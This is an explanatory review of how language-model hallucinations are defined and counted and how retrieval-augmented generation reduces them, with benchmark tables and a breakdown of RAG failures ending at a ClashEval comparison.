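# Retrieval-Augmented Generation, Chain-of-Verification and Multi-Agent Debate: How They Reduce Hallucinations in Language Models, and Where They Fall Short

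## What hallucinations are, how they are counted, and where the three methods intervene

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact although it is false or nothing in the material supplied to the model supports it. Chatbots write hallucinations as fluently as correct statements, so the prose gives readers no warning. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the examples of a financial chatbot that misstates the limits of an insurance policy and a legal system that misreads a clause in a regulation. Three widely used methods of reducing these errors are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) and multi-agent debate. Judging what each method achieves takes care, because researchers define and count hallucinations in different ways.

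### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its numerical weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next. Later stages of training reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer, but the model still writes token by token.

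Pesaranghader and Li illustrate the step with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". A model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. All three words make a grammatical and sensible sentence, but the correct one depends on the economic outlook on the day someone asks, and the procedure doesn't take that outlook into account. A model whose training text came mostly from a period of rising rates may well still give "raise" the highest probability after the outlook has changed. A model's parametric memory is what it can recall in this way from its trained weights, without looking anything up.

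The usual measure of a model's uncertainty is the entropy of its word probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probability is spread over many words and low when one word has nearly all of it. In the interest-rate example it is about 0.90; if one word had a probability of 0.9, it would fall to about 0.4. High entropy is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time with a probability close to one, which makes the entropy low. To catch such cases, Pesaranghader and Li recommend comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy over many answers. If a group of answers has an average confidence of 92% and only 75% of them are right, the model is overconfident by 17 percentage points. This comparison requires questions with known answers, so it shows how far to trust a model in general but cannot establish whether a particular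 sentence is true.

### False, or only unsupported

A factuality error is a false statement, while a faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied documents do not support, whether or not it is true. The distinction matters when a system gives the model documents to answer from.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting unsupported claims, uses an example from customer service. The model receives four sentences of company policy about a free trial, one of which gives its length as 14 days. None mentions email support, but the model writes that the trial includes priority email support. If the company does offer this, the claim is true but still a faithfulness error, because the model did not get it from the policy. Now suppose that the company shortened the trial to seven days last week and has not updated the policy page. If the model writes that the trial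 lasts 14 days, the policy fully supports the claim, but the claim is false.

Yu and colleagues deliberately test only for faithfulness. In many businesses the documents are the authoritative record, details differ between plans and change over time, and a checker can verify every claim using only the documents. However, their test misses any mistake in the documents themselves. A test of factuality would catch the outdated 14 days only if the checker had a better source than the company's own policy page, which checkers often lack.

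### What to divide by

The complete answer in the free-trial example contains five claims. Two contradict the policy: that it applies to all users, and that users need no verification. The claim about email support has no basis in the policy. The policy supports the other two, the 14 days and a single seven-day extension for verified new users. The hallucination rate is therefore 60% per claim but 100% per answer, because the rule that Yu and colleagues use counts a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unfaithful claim. An answer with twenty claims, one of them unfaithful, would also score 100% per answer, but 5% per claim. Counting per answer therefore tends to make long answers look bad, while counting per claim lets a model improve its figure by adding safe and trivial statements.

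FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known per-claim measure of factuality. It splits a long text, such as a biography, into single facts, checks each against a reference source and reports the share that the source supports. If the source supports 20 of a biography's 25 facts, the biography scores 80%. Splitting matters because one sentence can combine a correct date with a wrong place. Omissions do not lower the score, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than an informative one.

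Whichever unit one chooses, deciding which claims are wrong is hard. In Yu and colleagues' worked example, the support for the seven-day extension is spread over three of the four policy sentences. A checker that reads the policy two sentences at a time finds no support for the claim, but one that reads all four together does. Human annotators mostly make the opposite error and miss unsupported claims, so a published hallucination rate depends partly on how carefully they checked. In RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers, annotators marked the unsupported passages. When two independent reviewers rechecked 408 of these answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues re-annotated 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels contained.

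Hallucinations can also be counted per question. A model that lacks an answer can abstain, either by declining to answer or by responding "I don't know". Abstaining is often right, but a count of correct answers gives it no credit. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently, points out that this encourages models to attempt every question. The table shows two invented models on 100 questions each. Model A appears twice, once instructed to answer everything it can and once instructed to abstain when unsure.

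| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answering freely | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| A, abstaining when unsure | 75 | 5 | 20 | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| B, abstaining when unsure | 30 | 21 | 49 | 21% | 41% | 30% |

When it answers freely, model A has a hallucination rate of either 18% or 90%, depending on the measure. The first figure is how often the model misleads users across a whole set of questions like these, and the second is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. By the second measure, A looks three times as bad as B, although B gives more wrong answers and fewer than half as many right ones. When instructed to abstain, model A gives five fewer correct answers and thirteen fewer wrong ones, which is a good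 trade-off in a hospital but perhaps not in a pub quiz.

### The AA-Omniscience figures

The best current figures for leading models use the last of these denominators. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed for Artificial Analysis. The questions have short, exact answers in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source as not attempted. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the answers.

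With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* abstentions, Jackson and colleagues compute

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for every wrong answer but none for an abstention.

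Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%, so GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more readily than its predecessor.

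These numbers look very different when compared with how many questions each model gets right. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combined with the hallucination rate, it gives the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply about 65% correct and 17% wrong. The next table shows the same calculation for the two Gemini models and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

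| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | somewhat over half | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

The model with the best net score thus usually gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It ranks first because it lacks the right answer less often. The ranking also depends on letting one wrong answer cancel one right answer. If a wrong answer instead cancelled about three right ones, Gemini 4 Carbon would tie with Claude Fable 5.2, and with any larger penalty it would lead. A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8%. The rate can also change with reasoning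 effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is calculated only over the questions it did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of the model's statements that are false. The model ranks second in correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The questions are also much harder than what most people ask. Jackson and colleagues filtered them against leading models to keep the test difficult, and for the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. The rate also does not distinguish guesses from false memories. A model that is sure of a wrong date gets the same mark as one that picks a wrong date at random, and a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

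Jackson and colleagues also gave the models no documents or tools, and Artificial Analysis allows no tool use in the current version, which has 3,000 questions. The test therefore measures parametric memory and readiness to abstain, not faithfulness to documents. A product that looks things up before answering may do much better on the same questions, or may make mistakes that this test cannot detect. Jackson and colleagues argue that the abilities this test measures also help a model search, because it needs some knowledge of a field, such as its acronyms, to search it well, and a model that recognises the gaps in its knowledge can pass the right questions to a search tool.

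Progress on the test has been fast. When Jackson and colleagues published the first version in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best reached 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the current version is harder for most models, so the rise in the best score to 67 is a real improvement.

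### Where the three methods act

RAG changes what the model reads before it answers. A component called the retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and places the best of them in the model's input, so that the answer can draw more on those passages and less on parametric memory. CoVe checks the answer after the model has drafted it. The model writes questions that test its draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Only RAG inherently brings in information from outside the models' weights, so CoVe and debate, in their basic form, have to find errors using what the models already contain.

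## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what it improves

A RAG system prepares its documents in advance, then searches them each time someone asks a question. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) describes a typical system in full. It answers biomedical questions from 40,181 short passages taken from PubMed, a database of medical research. The steps below follow one of the paper's example questions, how bacteria evade the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The settings come from the paper, but the similarity scores and the answer are invented.

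### From documents to an answer

Developers first split the documents into shorter pieces called chunks, since whole documents would fill the model's input with irrelevant text. Bal and Puhan allow up to 512 tokens per chunk and let neighbouring chunks share 50 tokens, so that a sentence on the boundary usually appears whole in at least one of them. Their software cuts at a paragraph break if it can, otherwise at a line break or the end of a sentence, and between words only as a last resort. Most of the PubMed passages were already short enough, so the split produced only 45,491 chunks. Cruder methods cut after a fixed number of characters, which can separate a rule from its exception. In their joint guidance on RAG, Germany's data protection authorities recommend removing page numbers, headers and footers first, then making chunks that each contain a complete unit of meaning (Datenschutzkonferenz,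 *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, 2025).

An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In Bal and Puhan's system the list has 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have few words in common. Ciprofloxacin belongs to a family of drugs called fluoroquinolones, so a chunk about fluoroquinolone resistance should get a vector close to that of the ciprofloxacin question, even if it doesn't mention ciprofloxacin. A database stores the vectors with their chunks.

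When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the retriever compares this vector *q* with the vector *d* of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If vectors had two numbers instead of 1,536 and the question's vector were (0.8, 0.6), a chunk on fluoroquinolone resistance in *E. coli*, at (0.6, 0.8), would score 0.96. A chunk on ciprofloxacin doses for kidney patients, at (1, 0), would score 0.8, and one on the electrical resistance of skin, at (−0.6, 0.8), would score 0.

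The retriever passes on the *k* chunks with the highest scores. Bal and Puhan set *k* to 10. The chunk on doses might well be among them because it is about the right drug, even though it does not help answer the question. Many systems therefore add a reranking step, in which another model reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. Reranking is more precise than comparing vectors, because the embedding model had to compress the chunk before anyone asked the question. It is also much slower, so Bal and Puhan's reranker scores only the 30 chunks with the most similar vectors and keeps the best 10, which means it cannot recover any chunk that the vector search ranked lower.

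The software now builds the prompt, the complete text the language model receives. It numbers the ten chunks and places them between the instructions and the question. Bal and Puhan instruct the model to base its answer entirely on these documents, to cite a document number for each claim, and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents don't contain the answer.

The model then writes its answer token by token as usual, but the probability of each token now also depends on the retrieved chunks. It might write that many resistant bacteria have mutations in DNA gyrase, an enzyme that ciprofloxacin attacks, and cite documents 1 and 3. It might add that others pump the drug out of the cell, and cite document 4. The model generates these citation numbers the same way as the rest of the answer, so they can be wrong, and a reader has to open the documents to check whether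 they support the claims.

### The original formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave the method its name in 2020, and their system used the retrieved passages differently. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* they define the probability of an answer as a sum over passages:

p(*y*|*x*) = Σ p(*z*|*x*) p(*y*|*x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is one of the top *k* passages. The retriever gives each passage a weight, p(*z*|*x*), which grows with the similarity between the passage's vector and the question's. p(*y*|*x*, *z*) is the probability that the language model writes the answer *y* after reading the question and passage *z*. The model reads each passage separately, and the sum combines the results.

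Suppose the retriever gives a weight of 0.7 to the passage on fluoroquinolone resistance and 0.3 to the passage on doses. The model gives the answer "mutations in DNA gyrase" a probability of 0.5 after reading the first passage and 0.1 after reading the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. A wrong answer with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2 would get 0.095, because the passage that favours it has the lower weight.

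In this version, which Lewis and colleagues call RAG-Sequence, the model uses each passage to predict the whole answer. They also built RAG-Token, which recomputes the sum for every token, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. When they had it write a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had the most influence at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the influence of the passages evened out. Once a passage had supplied the beginning of a title, the language model could complete it from its parametric memory. So even in the original system, answers came partly from the documents and partly from the trained weights.

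Systems today usually paste all the passages into one prompt and compute p(*y*|*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) directly. The model can then connect facts from different passages, which is important because 99.2% of the questions in Bal and Puhan's dataset require information from more than one passage. The drawback is that the retriever's scores now decide only which passages get into the prompt. Once the passage on doses is included, its weight of 0.3 no longer limits its influence on the answer.

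Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, so the retriever learned to favour passages that made correct answers more likely. Developers can now skip this training and connect a ready-made embedding model to a ready-made language model, as Bal and Puhan did. This makes RAG much easier to set up, but the retriever no longer learns which passages help produce correct answers.

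### Why retrieval should reduce errors

One reason retrieval helps is that documents can be newer than the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave the same trained system a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other and asked who held each office. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy. Replacing the documents updated the system without further training, but the test also shows how completely such a system can depend on the date of its documents.

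Retrieval should also help with rare facts, which may appear only a few times in a model's training data. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited research papers, some real and some invented by the researchers. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real but obscure item leaves just enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess. If the retriever finds a document about the item, the model can answer from that document instead of guessing.

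Finally, people can check and correct documents. A reader who doubts the claim about DNA gyrase can look at the cited abstract, whereas a claim from parametric memory comes with no source. If the abstract is wrong, the operator can delete it, and later searches will not find it. The Datenschutzkonferenz counts this among the main advantages of RAG, but also points out that retrieval leaves the language model unchanged. False or outdated information in the weights can still end up in an answer.

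### Measured gains

Lewis and colleagues ran the first human evaluation in 2020, asking people to compare 452 pairs of quiz clues. One clue in each pair came from RAG-Token and the other from BART, the language model that RAG-Token uses. The evaluators judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. They rated both clues poor in another 17.7%, and in the rest they rated both good or did not agree. BART has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than current models, so the size of this gain has little bearing on them.

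*HalluHard* made a more recent comparison, using models from late 2025. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with the models on difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, a whole response counted as hallucinated if it used a package or function that did not exist. The table gives the hallucination rates of two models with and without web search.

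| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Most of the reduction came on questions about research papers and medical guidelines, where the answer depends on what a particular document contains. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

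These figures probably overstate how many false statements search prevented. Without search, a model has to cite from memory, and a true claim with a misremembered source counts as a hallucination. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell more for Claude, from 83.9% to 29.5%, than for GPT, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains the difference. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT more often found research papers, many of them PDF files that the models could not open.

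Search helps less when a model already answers accurately without it. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* show results for the GPT-5 models on FActScore and on two sets of questions from LongFact, a similar test of long answers. With browsing, GPT-5 Thinking's hallucination rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, but only from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8% on the two LongFact sets.

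The choice of documents makes a large difference too. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) put 62 questions about cancer to chatbots based on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models. The patient website of Japan's National Cancer Center covered 31 of them. Without documents, the chatbots answered every question, and about 40% of their answers contained hallucinations. With the website as their only source, GPT-4 produced no hallucinations and GPT-3.5 produced two. But GPT-4 declined to answer all 31 questions that the website did not cover, and also 9 of the 31 that it did.

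In the same study, other versions of the chatbots used Google results instead. On the 31 questions outside the website's scope, GPT-4 hallucinated in 6 cases, or 19%, down from 40%. But it attempted only 16 of these questions, so 38% of its attempts contained hallucinations. Web search seems to have reduced errors on these questions mainly by making the chatbot abstain more often, with little effect on the reliability of its answers.

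Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, come closer to isolating the effect of having the right document. They had Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, check 213 prescriptions from a hospital in China. In one run, the model relied on parametric memory. In the other, the software looked up each drug by its code and added the relevant parts of the official package insert to the prompt. This avoided the risk of a vector search returning the wrong drug, and the collection covered every drug in the test. Senior pharmacists found hallucinations in 42 of the 213 reviews without the inserts (19.7%) and in 10 with them (4.7%). They judged the reviews partly against the same inserts, which favoured the second run. Even so, the model hallucinated in some reviews when it had the correct document in its prompt.

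Specialist knowledge can also be supplied by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on material from the field. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compares the two methods. The average hallucination score, where lower is better, was 2.3 for the unmodified model, 1.4 with RAG, 1.3 with fine-tuning and 1.2 with both. The differences between the last three were not statistically significant. RAG's advantage over fine-tuning may therefore be less about accuracy than about letting operators update the documents and readers look them up.

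### Comparing search methods

If the right documents help so much, a better retriever should produce better answers. Bal and Puhan tested this by changing only the search method and keeping everything else the same. They used 250 questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions written by experts, and had GPT-4o-mini write the answers. In addition to plain vector search and reranking, they tried three methods:

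- Hybrid search combines vector similarity with a keyword score, which helps with exact names of drugs and genes.
- Query expansion has a language model rephrase the question in three ways, searches with each version and merges the results.
- Diversity search, known as maximal marginal relevance, skips chunks that closely resemble those it has already chosen.

In the table, precision is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, and recall is the share of the necessary evidence that those chunks contain. Relevancy measures how directly the final answer addresses the question. All three range from 0 to 1.

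| Search method | Precision | Recall | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.695 |
| Hybrid search | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.696 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.701 |
| Query expansion | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.680 |
| Diversity search | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.658 |
| No documents | – | – | 0.287 |

Reranking had the best precision and plain vector search the best recall, but the 95% confidence intervals of the top three methods overlap on every measure. The only clear results were that query expansion and diversity search performed poorly. Query expansion brought in many irrelevant chunks, probably because the questions were already specific and the rephrased versions drifted towards neighbouring topics. Diversity search left out necessary evidence that resembled other evidence. Bal and Puhan conclude that more complex retrieval does not reliably improve results on a collection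 of this size. They tried only one setting for each method, so better-tuned versions might do better.

Faithfulness barely varied across the five methods, ranging from 0.893 to 0.902. Bal and Puhan attribute this to the strict prompt, although they did not test a looser one. The gap in relevancy between any retrieval and none is much larger, at 0.287, but refusals may explain part of it, because the prompt told the model to report insufficient evidence if the documents did not contain the answer. The scores also warrant caution because GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers and none of the measures in the table directly tests whether an answer is true.

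### Retrieval on demand, grading and agentic search

All of these methods retrieve documents once, before the model starts to write, whether or not the question requires it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more flexible systems, describes several alternatives. One is retrieval on demand, in which the system searches only when the model appears to need information. FLARE, an early example, starts a search when token probabilities fall below a threshold as the model writes. This avoids unnecessary searches and allows new ones in the middle of a long answer, but a confidently wrong model may never trigger the search that would correct it.

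Other systems grade the retrieved passages before using them. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to retrieve, to judge whether each passage is relevant, and to criticise its own output. For the ciprofloxacin question, it should reject the passage on doses, which a basic system would leave in the prompt. Some filters also cut irrelevant text from within passages, which shortens the prompt but can delete a sentence that the answer needs.

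In agentic search, the model controls the whole process. It can search, read the results, discard them, reword the query, use another tool or answer. This is most useful when one search depends on the result of another. Suppose a user asks which other antibiotics are likely to fail against bacteria with the most common form of ciprofloxacin resistance. A passage listing drugs that attack DNA gyrase may not mention ciprofloxacin resistance, so its vector may be far from the question's. An agentic system can first search for the most common form of resistance, learn that it involves DNA gyrase, and then search for other drugs that attack it. Query expansion can't do this, because the model writes all the queries before it reads any results.

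Mishra and colleagues describe agentic search as a series of decisions. At each step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of its working memory, which contains the question, the passages found so far and its interim conclusions. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

R(*y*, *y*\*) − λ Σ C(*a*ₜ)

where R measures how good the answer *y* is compared with an ideal answer *y*\*, C is the cost of each action in time and computing, and λ sets how much cost matters. With a high λ the best strategy is to stop after a search or two, and with a low λ it is to keep looking. In practice nobody has the ideal answer while the system is running, so the model has to judge for itself when it has found enough. It can stop too early, or store a false conclusion in its working memory and base every later query on it. Mishra and colleagues also note that the field has no standard way to evaluate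 these systems, which makes it hard to tell how much each added step improves the answers.

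## Where retrieval-augmented generation fails, step by step

A RAG system can fail at six points. The documents may be wrong, outdated or missing. The retriever may return passages that do not contain the answer. The model may overlook the answer in the passages, follow the wrong one when a passage and its parametric memory conflict, add claims that the passages do not support, or cite a passage that does not support the sentence. Each failure needs a different remedy, so developers first have to find out where their errors arise. Most experiments that separate these failures used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are much stronger, so their percentages are a better guide to where errors come from than to how often they occur today.

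### The source is wrong, outdated or missing

If a document is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. Lewis and colleagues' test with an outdated copy of Wikipedia is an extreme case. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, mention the more ordinary question of how many food allergens labels in the United States must declare. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame joined the list. Even a system that accurately followed a page from 2022 would answer eight, and that answer would pass a test of faithfulness to that page.

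An operator can correct or delete a bad page in its own collection, but not one on the open web. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) mentions that Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages.

Information is often missing even when people choose the sources. FreshQA is a set of questions about facts that change over time, and its curators list web pages that should support each answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, downloaded the pages for 452 of the questions and had a language model judge whether the text contained enough information to answer. The model judged the text insufficient for 22.6% of the questions. Joren and colleagues kept only the first 6,000 tokens for each question, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Some pages may have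 changed since the curators chose them, and the judging model makes mistakes. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the 20 passages supplied with each question were insufficient in 55.4% of cases.

### The passages are on the right subject but lack the answer

A passage can closely resemble the question without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan give this example: which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its code? One passage explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typing mistake in the address. This is on topic but does not answer the question. The model needs a passage that names CERN, the European physics laboratory.

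Joren and colleagues therefore ask whether the retrieved context is sufficient rather than relevant. Context *C* is sufficient for question *Q* if there is an answer *A*′ that is plausible given the information in *C*. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition does not depend on the correct answer, so software can apply it while a system is running. For the same reason, an outdated page that lists eight allergens counts as sufficient.

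Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages by hand to find out what models do when the passages are sufficient to answer the question and when they are not. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
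|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages were insufficient, the models abstained in only 50–73% of cases. When they did answer, all except GPT-4o were wrong more often than right. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave 21 wrong answers and 5 right ones. With groups this small, a difference of a few percentage points between two models is little evidence that one is better.

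Retrieval also seems to make models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that finds the answer has no reason to abstain. But wrong answers can also increase. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that additional context of any kind makes a model more confident.

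The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The 66.1% covers only the questions for which the passages were insufficient, and these may be harder than the rest. The prompt may also have contributed, since it required the models to end with "The answer is:" and did not mention abstaining, whereas Bal and Puhan gave their model a set phrase to use when the evidence was insufficient.

Refusing to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers. On FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA (a set of questions about Wikipedia articles), the larger models correctly answered roughly 35–62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. For others, the passages supplied one missing fact and parametric memory supplied the rest. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's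 estimate of its own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld the riskiest. This raised the share of the system's given answers that were correct by 2–10%.

Training a model to abstain backfired. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 MuSiQue questions after replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

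### The model overlooks the evidence

Even with sufficient passages, the models in the table above answered 3–25% of questions wrongly. Sometimes they failed to combine facts from different passages or made arithmetic errors, but in many other cases Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause.

The best-known explanation is the position of the evidence. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing the answer to different places in the prompt. Models of the time did best when the passage was near the beginning or end, and worse when it was in the middle.

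Models now accept far longer prompts, but they do not necessarily use everything in them. Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept a million tokens, and Joren and colleagues gave it at most 6,000. When the context contained enough information to answer the question, the model answered correctly 89.1% of the time on FreshQA, 83.4% on MuSiQue and 67.5% on HotpotQA. A lack of space cannot explain the remaining failures, although some may reflect mistakes in the benchmarks' answers.

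Adding more passages can make answers less accurate. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the relevant one, the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Opus fell. Raising *k*, the number of chunks the retriever passes on, makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer but also gives the model more text to search.

Models detect hallucinations better when they check text in smaller portions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for unsupported statements in 408 answers. When it compared each whole answer with all the documents at once, it caught 63.0% of the answers with hallucinations. It caught 71.8% when the software first split the answer into single claims and compared each with windows of 25 sentences, then with the full text. The gain was much larger for locating the unsupported words. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the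 share of errors found, rose from 0.08 to 0.40. This method needs many more calls to the model for every answer.

### The passage conflicts with parametric memory

When a passage contradicts what a model can recall, the model has to follow one or the other. *ClashEval* tests this choice with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Wu and colleagues first asked each question without a document, then with one that contained either the original answer or an altered one. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

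When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct dose is 30 mg. When it was given a document that listed the dose as 30 mg or 45 mg, it answered with the document's figure. When the document listed 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

The table covers only cases in which either the document or the model's own answer was right. The rows for each case do not add up to 100% because the models sometimes gave an answer that matched neither.

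| Model | Document wrong: model followed it | Document wrong: model kept its own correct answer | Document right: model followed it | Document right: model kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
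| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

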